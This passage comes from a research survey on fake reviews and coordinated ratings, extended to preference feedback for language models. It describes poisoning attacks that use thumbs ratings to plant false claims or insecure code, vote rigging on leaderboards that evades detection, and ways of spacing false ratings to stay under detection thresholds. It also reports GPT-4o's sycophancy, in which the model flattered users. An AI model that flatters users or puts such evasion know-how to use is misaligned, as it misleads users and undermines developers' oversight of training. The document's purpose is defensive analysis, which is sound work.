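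To separate the effect of the reviews from that of price cuts and advertising, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-eight products happened to start recruiting reviewers just before or during this purge and gained almost no reviews from recruiting. Their sales rank, where a lower number means more sales, worsened by about 22%, while the other products' rank improved by about 16%. Both groups had recruited reviewers, so the difference should mostly reflect the reviews that stayed up.

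The comparison is weakened because the unlucky sellers all started recruiting while the COVID-19 pandemic was changing what people bought. The analysis by He and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected every product in a given week, but that doesn't remove changes that affected some kinds of product more than others. After they matched similar products, only 48 of the 78 remained. Still, the unlucky products didn't differ noticeably from the others in pricing or advertising, and their sales had followed a similar trend until shortly before recruitment began.

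Sales fell after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio report in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* that the average rating in new reviews dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews was 70% higher than before the campaign. Many customers apparently felt misled, which counts against the theory that sellers of good new products use fake reviews as a kind of advertising.

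Amazon's search results give some evidence of how a commercial ranking system responds to purchases as well as ratings. Paid reviewers searched for a product by keyword and then bought it, which could look like strong evidence that the product suited the search. The products rose in the results once recruitment began and had lost little of that gain two months after it ended. But sellers were also cutting prices and buying more advertising at the time, and He and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The simulations in earlier sections usually measure an attack's effect only once, right after the attack, so they would miss an advantage that outlasts the campaign.

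### How much Amazon deleted, and how late

Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers He and colleagues had seen recruiting reviewers, compared with 23% on the comparison products. The deleted reviews had been visible for a median of 53 days and a mean of over 100. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers had finished before Amazon acted. A detector with high recall in an experiment can still catch fraud too late to prevent the damage.

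The 43% is a share of all reviews on these products, not Amazon's recall, because He and colleagues could see which sellers were buying reviews but not which reviews they had bought. The 23% may include honest reviews that Amazon deleted by mistake, or fake ones for sellers who recruited somewhere the research assistants didn't look.

The deleted reviews had more photographs than the ones that remained and were about a fifth longer. On Yelp, people whose reviews the filter hid tended to write short reviews. Sellers in the Facebook groups asked for detailed reviews with photographs because these look genuine, so a detector trained on Yelp to flag short reviews would have relied on the wrong signal.

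### Finding buyers through shared reviewers

The follow-up study looked for products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than judging each review. It linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Ordinary products draw reviewers from millions of customers, while sellers who use the Facebook groups draw on a much smaller pool, so their products share reviewers unusually often.

One useful feature was the *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs of a product's neighbours in this network that are also linked to each other. If a product shares reviewers with four others, those four form six pairs. If five of the six pairs also share reviewers, the coefficient is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

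He and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest. Network features did better than review text, images, or data such as ratings and timing on every measure of accuracy. Adding all the other features helped only slightly. Grouping closely connected products also identified buyers of fake reviews without any labels.

This signal should be harder to remove than suspicious wording. A seller can easily ask for better-written reviews, but avoiding shared reviewers means finding people who don't work for other sellers. The method may still work less well elsewhere than it did in the test, because the known buyers all came from the same kind of Facebook group and would naturally share reviewers. Sellers who recruit through a different broker might form a separate cluster, or none if the broker has enough reviewers that the sellers don't share them.

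UCLA Anderson Review describes a larger trial on Amazon's home and kitchen department, with 65,000 products and 6.1 million reviewers. The method flagged about 1,500 products, and according to the researchers' own model, the sellers of a large share of them were probably buying reviews. The model's result is weaker evidence than the original test, because nobody had seen these sellers recruiting reviewers.

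*Leveraging Public Traces*, from June 2026, includes an outside check of that kind. Its method uses only public data and recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom observers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products already seen in the Facebook groups. The other 13 could be mistakes, or they could come from buyers whom nobody had noticed. The 92.2% covers only reviewers recruited through channels that someone was watching, and recall may be lower for the rest.

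### What a count of removed reviews leaves out

Regulators have an interest in these numbers too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in 2019 against a weight-loss supplement firm that had bought fake Amazon reviews, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in 2020. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. But regulators usually can't see the private data platforms use to find fakes, so they often have to rely on what the platforms publish.

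Platforms often publish the number of reviews they have removed or blocked, but this number doesn't show what share of fake reviews they caught. Suppose a platform reports a million removals, and 900,000 of the removed reviews were fake. The platform caught 90% of fake reviews if users posted a million that year, but only 10% if they posted nine million. A rise from one year to the next is also hard to interpret, because it could mean more fraud, better detection, or a stricter filter that removes more honest reviews.

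To estimate how many fake reviews a platform missed, an auditor needs a sample of fakes that the platform didn't choose. The auditor could record 1,000 reviews as sellers buy them and check a week later how many are still visible. If the platform had removed 600, its one-week recall for that kind of fraud would be about 60%. To measure how often the platform removes honest reviews, the auditor would need a separate sample of reviews known to be honest.

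## How does feedback on language models differ from ratings of items?

Thousands of people may rate the same film, and the film doesn't depend on who rates it. The person who rates a language model's response is usually the only one who has seen it, and helped produce it by writing the prompt. A false rating can therefore affect a language model differently than it affects a recommender.

### Raters seldom share an item

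In feedback on language models, an item is a prompt together with a response. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that a model with a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) and a limit of K tokens at a time has about V^K possible items. At the low end of their range, where V is 32,000 and K is 2,048, that number has more than 9,000 digits.

A ratings table with one column per response would therefore have only one rating in almost every column. Two people with identical tastes would have rated no items in common, so a recommender couldn't calculate their similarity. RDMA, the feature that measures disagreement with an item's average rating, would be 0 for everyone, because the average of one rating is that rating.

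Paid raters are an exception, since a developer can show the same pair of responses to several of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) assumes data of this kind. The amount of feedback per person also varies greatly. Bose and colleagues used a set of Reddit summaries in which 40 workers compared about 4,000 pairs each. PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has an average of 5.7 conversations per person, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026).

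### The rater chooses what to rate

A chat user can't write the model's response, but can ask for a particular kind of response and then reward it, whereas a shill who rates a film has no way to change the film.

Because chat users write their own prompts, one account can also submit many ratings on the same subject. Film sites normally keep one rating per account for each film, so an attacker who wants 200 false ratings of a film needs 200 accounts. A chat user can ask about the same film 200 times and rate each response. Unless the developer limits how many of an account's ratings it uses, the attacker doesn't need Sybil identities.

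### One model serves everyone

Fake profiles in a user-based recommender mainly affect people with similar tastes, but preference tuning usually changes one model that answers every user. The effect therefore depends on what people ask instead of on whose tastes the attacker imitated. Greg Linden's argument that personalization makes spam less rewarding doesn't apply to such a model. (An attacker can also rig votes on a public chatbot leaderboard, but that changes a model's ranking, and its behaviour only if a developer trains on the votes.)

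The effect of a rating also spreads further in a language model than in a recommender system. A language model has no separate entry for each response, so training on one rated response changes the parameters that produce all the others, including responses to prompts the raters never saw. Without this, feedback would be nearly useless, because most future responses will be new. But it also means an attacker's prompts don't have to match the questions other people will ask. Researchers have to measure how far the effect of a false rating spreads, and the results so far are mixed.

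### What developers say about live feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

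OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the company trains models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

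OpenAI doesn't attribute any of this to an attack. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so many honest raters may have pushed the model in the same direction without coordinating. Before the launch, OpenAI also tested the update with a small number of users, using measures that included their thumbs ratings. These users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. If the same bias affects both training and testing, the test is a poor check on the training.

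Neither statement gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of ratings behind it, or any method for excluding suspicious accounts. Without these, an outsider can't estimate how many false ratings would have a noticeable effect. The statements also leave unclear how OpenAI used thumbs data in training before April.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat model in commercial use, is more specific about why thumbs are a poor target for training. Its developers trained models to predict a thumbs-up and found several biases:

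- Users often skip rating an early clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Many ratings come at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the activity instead of the response.
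- The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The developers concluded that training directly on these predictions would exploit the biases, so they used the predictions only as additional scores when ranking sampled responses. False ratings could still influence that ranking, but less directly.

Some training doesn't use ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking the answer to a maths problem. The paper calls this essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. That protects skills with checkable answers, but a developer who wants to know whether an explanation was clear or the tone was right still needs someone's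 opinion.

### How quickly each side sees results

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, an attacker who gives false ratings may wait months for a model trained on them, and then can't easily tell whether the ratings had any effect, because each update combines many changes. By contrast, the attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation could check the site's recommendations after every round and adjust.

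The delay affects defenders too, since they can't see how a batch of feedback changes a model until they have trained on it. OpenAI recognized the sycophancy problem within two days of completing the rollout, and reversing the update took about another day. But that fault appeared in conversations on many subjects, and a false claim about one small company might go unnoticed for much longer.

Some language models are retrained quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor also describes using user interactions to produce a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Both an attacker and the operator could learn much faster from such a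 system. Cursor calls the approach unusual and says most other providers release a new model every few months.

### Early experiments gave the attacker access to the data

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers the case of developers who download public preference data that an attacker might have altered. The attacker adds complete examples, writing the responses as well as choosing which one to prefer. The attacker aims to make a model mention one of six names, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably.

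They added 2,000 false pairs to about 44,000 comparisons. In 88% of cases, the reward model trained on the result scored the attacker's text above the response that people had originally preferred, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 71.8% with or without the attack. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the attack, as would one who checked only mean absolute error in Lam and Riedl's experiments.

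Baumgärtner and colleagues then had the language model write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the language model produced the kind of text the attacker wanted.

The choice of false examples matters as well as their number. *SAFER* (2025) found that poisoning randomly selected preference data barely changed a reward model. When the attacker used reward scores to select the data and poisoned more of it, one model's safety score fell from 89.9 to 77.7 and its chat score from 88.8 to 57.5. Careless mistakes by honest raters probably resemble the random case. But an attacker who can select and change examples has far more control than someone pressing a thumbs-up button.

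### What an ordinary user could do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker can do with only a prompt box and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. To measure an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, where 10% of the 2,000 examples were false. Most of the experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training, the model chose the planted claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of answers to open-ended questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model a false fact as well as a style, but ordinary users don't have direct access to the training data.

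For the ordinary user, Hillel and colleagues designed prompts that make the model choose more or less at random between a normal response and a false one. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false response and a thumbs-down to the normal one. The randomness is useful because the attacker can't reward a response that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears teaches the model very little. The models gave the false response often enough for an attacker to reward it. Qwen, the other 7-billion-parameter model in the study, gave it 47% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only in this first step and did not train it on false feedback.

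Most of their training runs used *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated response, it calculates

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The term z measures how far the model has drifted overall, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making liked responses more probable and disliked ones less probable. The formula does not depend on who gave the rating or whether anyone else agreed.

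The table shows how often the model gave the planted response after training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the simulated attacker. The range for the invented animal covers two versions of the attack.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Mostly unaffected |
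| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly unaffected |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

In the multiple-choice test, the attack raised the result for the invented animal from 5% to 51%. That is a large change, but the model had only two options, so 51% is about what random guessing would give and doesn't show that the model reliably chose the false claim. The 34% for financial news shows that this small model was already unreliable on that subject before the attack.

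The attack on facts had little effect on answers to open-ended questions, the kind people normally ask a chatbot, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were false. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, the model gave the planted response 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect that more false feedback would overcome the model's existing knowledge, but they haven't shown this.

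The insecure code result is more worrying. After the attack, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training a model to favor one familiar behavior over another is easier than training it to contradict facts it has learned. If they are right, feedback poisoning threatens choices between plausible alternatives, such as which product to recommend, more than it threatens well-known facts, though they did not test product recommendations.

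The choice of training method also mattered more than their conclusion suggests. They repeated the invented-animal attack with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, and reported 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended questions. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%, whether it is the final rate or the increase. The result supports the claim that the attack isn't confined to one method, but gives little reason to expect it to work equally well on all methods.

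### The number of false ratings and their share

Hillel and colleagues report that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the data. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. They explain that ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects, so adding more of them does little to cancel the attack.

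*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly grows with the amount of clean training data. This is a good reason not to assume that millions of honest ratings will make a few hundred false ones harmless, but it doesn't show how many false ratings an attack would need. A document's author controls every word of it, while a rater can only reward or discourage what the model produces. A developer may also combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI does, or discard some ratings before training.

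Another reason for caution is that 2,000 false examples had little effect on the results for open-ended questions. The experiment also used 10,000 ordinary examples, which is few compared with the feedback a large chat service could collect, so it doesn't show whether 100 false ratings would still matter among ten million.

By analogy with recommenders, language models should be easiest to manipulate on obscure subjects, which have few honest ratings to counteract the attacker's. No genuine user had rated responses about the invented animal, just as few real users have rated an obscure film. If thousands of people rate answers about a well-known company, many of them will reward responses that contradict the attacker. Hillel and colleagues did not vary the amount of honest feedback on the target subject, so their results do not test this prediction.

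### Reward models that work like recommenders

Personalized reward models are the closest counterpart to collaborative filtering. They predict which response each person would prefer, using what they have learned from everyone. Bose and colleagues apply matrix factorization to an imaginary table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Since there are far too many items to store numbers for each one, LoRe uses a function that reads a prompt and a response and calculates a short list of scores. A user's reward for a response is then

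reward(u, x, y) = Σ w(u, k) × R(k, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, R(k, x, y) is the response's score number k, and w(u, k) is the weight that user u gives to that score. Each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The probability that the user prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward).

Suppose the first score measures brevity and the second measures detail, although learned scores rarely have such clear meanings. A short response scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and a longer one scores 0.5 and 1.5. Alice weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, so the rewards are 1.6 for the short response and 0.7 for the longer one. The model predicts a 71% chance that she prefers the short one. Bob's weights are reversed, so his chance of preferring it is 29%. For a new user, LoRe keeps the score function fixed and learns only the weights, which takes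 just a few comparisons.

A fake account's weights affect only the predictions for that account, but all accounts share the score function, which training also fits to the fake account's comparisons. A group of fake accounts could prefer short responses, as Alice does, but always choose whichever response praises a certain brand. Training could then reduce the model's errors by making the first score reward praise for the brand as well as brevity. The personalized model would then promote the brand to Alice much more than to Bob. This would be equivalent to a segment attack, but it is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result.

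The equations also show when extra accounts help an attacker. LoRe averages the errors within each user's comparisons before summing across users, so every account has the same total weight. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that gives every comparison the same weight instead. Suppose 643 honest users have made four comparisons each, and an attacker adds 400 false comparisons.

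| How the attacker spreads 400 comparisons | Share of the total weight if accounts count equally | Share if comparisons count equally |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| 100 accounts with four each | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Counting accounts equally makes one very active attacker almost irrelevant, but it brings back the incentive to create Sybil identities.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, is even closer to a film recommender, because it assumes that several people have rated the same pairs of responses. PReF also generates the questions it uses to learn a new user's tastes. An attacker can't write prompts at that stage to produce a particular response, so a false rating gives them less control.

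It isn't clear how much these models learn about individuals. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of preferences correctly on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a reward model shared by everyone. When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce LoRe's results, they found a bug in the published code. It formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so the model could identify the right answer from stray brackets and quotation marks. In their tests, fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. The LoRe team told them in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published numbers, although neither figure matches the original 71.0%.

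Their own method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a large set of comparisons from five countries, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM either. The method did recover individual tastes planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong ones. They acknowledge that it may miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

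If a personalized model has learned little about individual tastes, an attacker can't easily target one group of users by imitating them. False comparisons would mainly change the part of the model that all users share, and so the responses everyone receives.

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies a kind of system that connects the two fields directly. A language model suggests items from a fixed catalogue for a user, an ordinary collaborative filter scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards. Fake profiles that raise the filter's score for a target item would therefore also raise the reward for recommending it. The filter doesn't change while the language model is training, so the attacker would have to get those profiles into the filter's data beforehand.

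## Which detection signals carry over to coordinated raters of model outputs?

Most detectors start from accounts that have rated the same item, which are rare in chat feedback. Unlike a film site, however, a chat service has the full text of what each person asked and what the model replied. Whether a signal carries over depends largely on whether that text, or some other record, can make up for the lack of shared items.

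### Disagreement with other raters

Without an item average to compare ratings against, a developer could train a reward model on other people's feedback and count how often an account's ratings differ from the model's predictions.

But honest raters often disagree with reward models too. At the 72% accuracy that Baumgärtner and colleagues measured on their smaller data set, an honest rater would disagree with the model on about 28 comparisons in 100, give or take four or five. An attacker who judges 95 pairs honestly and lies about five would disagree on about 32, which is well within the normal range. If the attacker's earlier ratings are already in the reward model's training data, the model may even agree with the lies.

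Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective against their attack because the false responses are close in wording and meaning to the ones people had preferred. That is a good reason to doubt any detector that examines one pair at a time. But in each attack on that data set, all the false pairs mentioned the same name, so counting names would probably have revealed that something was wrong.

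Disagreement with other raters is a more useful signal where many people judge the same thing. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. The site picks the models (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), so votes on the same pair accumulate. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a test that compares the votes from each internet address with earlier votes on the same pairs. In the simulations of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a similar test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), one attack cut detection to 20% by casting about a fifth of its votes normally, and lost less than 15% of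 its gain in rank.

### Similar profiles without shared items

Two accounts that have never rated the same response may still have rated responses on the same subject. A program can convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and then group prompts with similar embeddings into topics. If the detector treats each topic as an item, an account's profile becomes its approval rate for each topic, and the older similarity measures work again, at least in principle.

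In practice the profiles would contain little data. Two PRISM volunteers, with only a handful of conversations each, would seldom share more than one topic. Whether two accounts share several unusual topics would therefore probably be more informative than how closely their ratings agree.

An attacker can also reword the prompts. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, studied a related problem, in which an attacker plants several documents supporting the same false claim for a model to look up. Filters that look for near-identical wording caught every group of copied documents but missed some groups with varied wording. Comparing meanings to catch the remaining 14.2% meant wrongly flagging legitimate documents on the same topic nine times as often. A detector of coordinated prompts would probably face the same trade-off, since honest people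 asking about the same product also write prompts with similar meanings.

Fake accounts can resemble each other less than honest ones do. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested fake participants in a system where hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of patient records. Once each fake added its own random noise, the fakes were less alike than the real hospitals, whose updates all reflected the same clinical patterns. Honest raters can similarly resemble each other because they judge the same model outputs. If a model gives a plainly wrong answer to a common question, thousands of strangers will give it the same rating.

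### A burst of ratings on one topic

Grouping by topic also makes target concentration measurable. Suppose a chat service receives 2,000,000 ratings a week, of which about 40 normally concern one kitchen appliance, and a campaign adds 60 thumbs-up ratings for responses that praise it. The overall approval rate would rise by at most 60 ÷ 2,000,060, or about 0.003 percentage points, which is too little for anyone watching that rate to notice.

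The count for the topic, however, rises from about 40 to 100. If ratings arrive independently, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Here that is √40, or about 6.3, so the week's total is 60 ÷ 6.3, or about 9.5, standard deviations above the expected count. A campaign this small could still matter, since Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 false examples in one of their much smaller tests.

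A developer who doesn't know the target has to watch every topic. If all the ratings fall into topics of this size, there are 50,000 topics. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 59 ratings, would go off by chance for about 145 topics every week. Raising the threshold to 70 ratings reduces this to about one false alarm every two weeks and still catches the campaign easily. But an attacker who spreads the same 60 ratings over three weeks adds only 20 a week and has about an 80% chance of never setting off the alarm.

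The result also depends on how broad the topics are. If the program puts the appliance in a general kitchen topic with 2,000 ratings a week, 60 more ratings are an increase of only 1.3 standard deviations. If it splits questions about the appliance into 12 narrow topics with three or four ratings each, and the attacker covers them all evenly, each topic's count rises by about 2.7 standard deviations, which is unremarkable among hundreds of thousands of topics. A developer could count at several levels of detail, though this would produce more false alarms. Grouping the responses as well as the prompts would also help, because an attacker can avoid naming the product in the prompt but needs the model to mention it in the response.

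The Poisson model underestimates how much real traffic varies, because people don't decide independently what to talk about. The appliance might go on sale, appear on television or be reported to have caught fire. Chiang and colleagues saw spikes in voting whenever Chatbot Arena added models or updated its ranking. If such events raise the standard deviation of the weekly count from 6.3 to 20, the campaign is only three standard deviations above normal. An attacker can also wait for a product launch and add the false ratings to a genuine burst.

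The mix of ratings can help separate a campaign from news coverage. If 70% of the usual 40 ratings are positive, the campaign's 60 positive ratings raise the share to 88%. News coverage would increase the number of ratings without necessarily changing that share. But a product launch can also change the share, because it attracts fans and may attract many thumbs-down ratings if the model knows nothing about the new product.

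### From the burst to the accounts behind it

A developer can't tell from a burst alone which of the 100 ratings are false. If one account gave 60 of them, those 60 are obviously the false ones, and a limit on ratings per account would have prevented the problem. If 60 accounts gave one each, the developer can check whether the same accounts appear in other bursts.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, propose a score that does this in two steps. Their method first measures how far the ratings in a given period differ from the usual ones, without looking at who gave them:

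d = distance(current ratings, usual ratings) − distance expected by chance

The subtraction matters because even honest samples never match the usual pattern exactly, and without it every account would look more suspicious the longer it stayed active. Only then does the method look at the accounts, and add up the values of d for the periods in which each one took part:

score(u) = Σ (number of ratings by u in the period) × d

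For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the distance is the change in the share of positive ratings. In the appliance example it is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. We would expect about 0.04 of that by chance, so d is about 0.14. Each of the 60 false accounts gets 0.14, but so does every honest person who gave one rating that week. After four such campaigns, each false account has a score of about 0.6. An honest person is unlikely to have been in all four, and their values of d outside the campaigns should average about zero.

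Guo and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, not on feedback about language models. They took blocks of 30 reviews, changed six ratings in each to five stars, and attributed the changed ratings to invented accounts. When each account was used once, the AUC was 0.5, no better than chance. When each was used 16 times, the AUC was 0.80, but those accounts were also much more active than most real ones. In a stricter test, they compared accounts used eight times with otherwise identical accounts whose ratings had not been changed, and the AUC was 0.74.

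Ordinary change in the ratings was a bigger problem. The value of d averaged 0.104 on later reviews that nobody had altered for the experiment, while the planted ratings added only 0.076. Some of that 0.104 could come from real fraud, but customers' opinions of a product also change over time. When d is usually positive, active honest accounts accumulate high scores. An investigator would have had to check the 5,144 highest-scoring accounts to find half of the planted ones among about 1.7 million real accounts. Sorting accounts by number of reviews would have required only 907 checks, because few real customers had eight or more reviews in that data.

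The method also requires the attacker to reuse accounts, and Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from its scope. Assuming reuse is reasonable for sellers of fake reviews, who have many customers. But someone who wants to promote a single product to a single model may need each account only once.

### Timing, devices and networks

Timing carries over directly, because a platform can timestamp ratings of model outputs as easily as Facebook Likes. But it only helps detect attackers who are in a hurry, like those SynchroTrap targeted on Facebook. If a chat model learns from feedback every few months, an attacker has plenty of time to spread the ratings out.

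A chat service can compare the length of a response with the time the user took to rate it, a timing signal that film ratings don't offer. Someone who approves a 600-word response after one second hasn't read it. This check would expose a crude script, but it would also flag honest people who skim, and a better script would avoid detection by waiting longer before rating.

Shared devices and networks can link accounts even when their prompts and ratings have nothing in common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) provides an example from outside chat, in a system that records ratings of AI agents on public blockchains, where anyone can trace which account sent money to which. The study looked for reviewers with a common source of funds and flagged a large amount of feedback as coming from Sybil identities. Removing that feedback often left an agent with no ratings rather than a different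 score.

A chat service can't trace its users' money in this way, but it might look for accounts that share an internet address, payment card or device identifier. Honest users can share these too, as when students use the same university network or relatives use the same tablet. An attacker can also route each account through a different connection or pay real people to use their own phones. Doing so raises the cost per rating, so this signal works better against cheap attacks than expensive ones.

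### What the account talks about

SemanticShield, Li and colleagues' auditing system, uses a language model to judge whether a real person would plausibly have chosen a list of films or clothes. Chat logs contain far more text than such a list, so this signal might seem the easiest to reuse.

But it isn't clear what an implausible chat history looks like. A genuine user might ask about a tax form, a rash, a Python error and a wedding speech in one afternoon. SemanticShield's instructions include a description of how genuine users of the service behave, and a developer would struggle to write one for a general chatbot. Its lightweight first stage wouldn't transfer directly either, because both of its filters need a shared catalogue.

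A developer could look for signs of manipulation instead of incoherence. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues designed, the user tells the model to flip a coin and gives it the exact words to say for heads and for tails. A thumbs-up on a response that the user dictated is very weak evidence of quality, whoever gave it. A program could search for responses that repeat a long passage from the prompt and exclude their ratings from training, without deciding whether the person is an attacker. This would also exclude a few honest ratings, such as those from people who asked the model to correct a typo.

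Attackers can respond by changing the prompts. Hillel and colleagues tried several ways of asking for a random choice, and mixing them worked about as well as repeating one, or slightly better. An attacker could also ask for a review that praises a product without specifying the wording. This gives the attacker less control over the response but looks like an ordinary request from a marketing department. A language model could also write a few dozen unrelated conversations for each account as cover, at little cost.

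### Borrowing overlap from paid annotation

Developers who pay people to compare responses decide what each person sees, so they can create the overlap that chat feedback lacks. The simplest way is to include comparisons with known answers, such as a correct calculation paired with a wrong one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use such comparisons to encourage careful work.

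Suppose raters must correctly answer at least 14 of 20 questions with known answers. If a careful rater gets 90% right and a random clicker gets 50%, almost every careful rater passes, but only about 6% of random clickers do. This check is useful because careless ratings can do damage even when they aren't coordinated. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes were poor-quality, whether from apathetic or malicious voters, models could move by up to five places on a leaderboard.

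A competent attacker passes known-answer comparisons about arithmetic, however, because they have no reason to lie about it. To catch someone promoting the appliance, the developer would have to guess the target in advance and include a known-answer comparison about it. Many comparisons also have no right answer, and honest annotators disagree on them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies this as a basic difficulty in monitoring people who supply preference data.

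Developers can also repeat a prompt to see whether a rater gives the same answer twice, but excluding inconsistent raters may remove the wrong people. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluded the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have been unsure about hard cases. The check would also miss an attacker who answers consistently by following a written plan.

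*Rater-reliability models* don't need known answers. The best-known was introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979. It treats the correct answers and each rater's error rate as unknown, and estimates them in turn:

1. Estimate each answer by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to more accurate raters.
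4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest version, with two possible answers, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a ÷ (1 − a)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, and someone who guesses gets 0.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, extends the idea to comparisons. It gives every response i a quality score s(i) and every rater k a reliability η(k):

P(rater k prefers i to j) = η(k) × σ(s(i) − s(j)) + (1 − η(k)) × σ(s(j) − s(i))

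Here σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A reliability of 1 means the rater tends to choose the better response, 0.5 means the choice carries no information, and 0 means the rater tends to choose the worse one. Crowd-BT can learn even from a rater who always lies, by reversing that person's votes.

Both models assume that raters make mistakes independently, and can fail badly when they don't. Suppose four honest raters are each right 80% of the time. Three others always agree with one another because they follow a shared rule that is unrelated to quality and right half the time.

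| Step | Estimated accuracy, honest raters | Estimated accuracy, coordinated raters | Total weight, honest | Total weight, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
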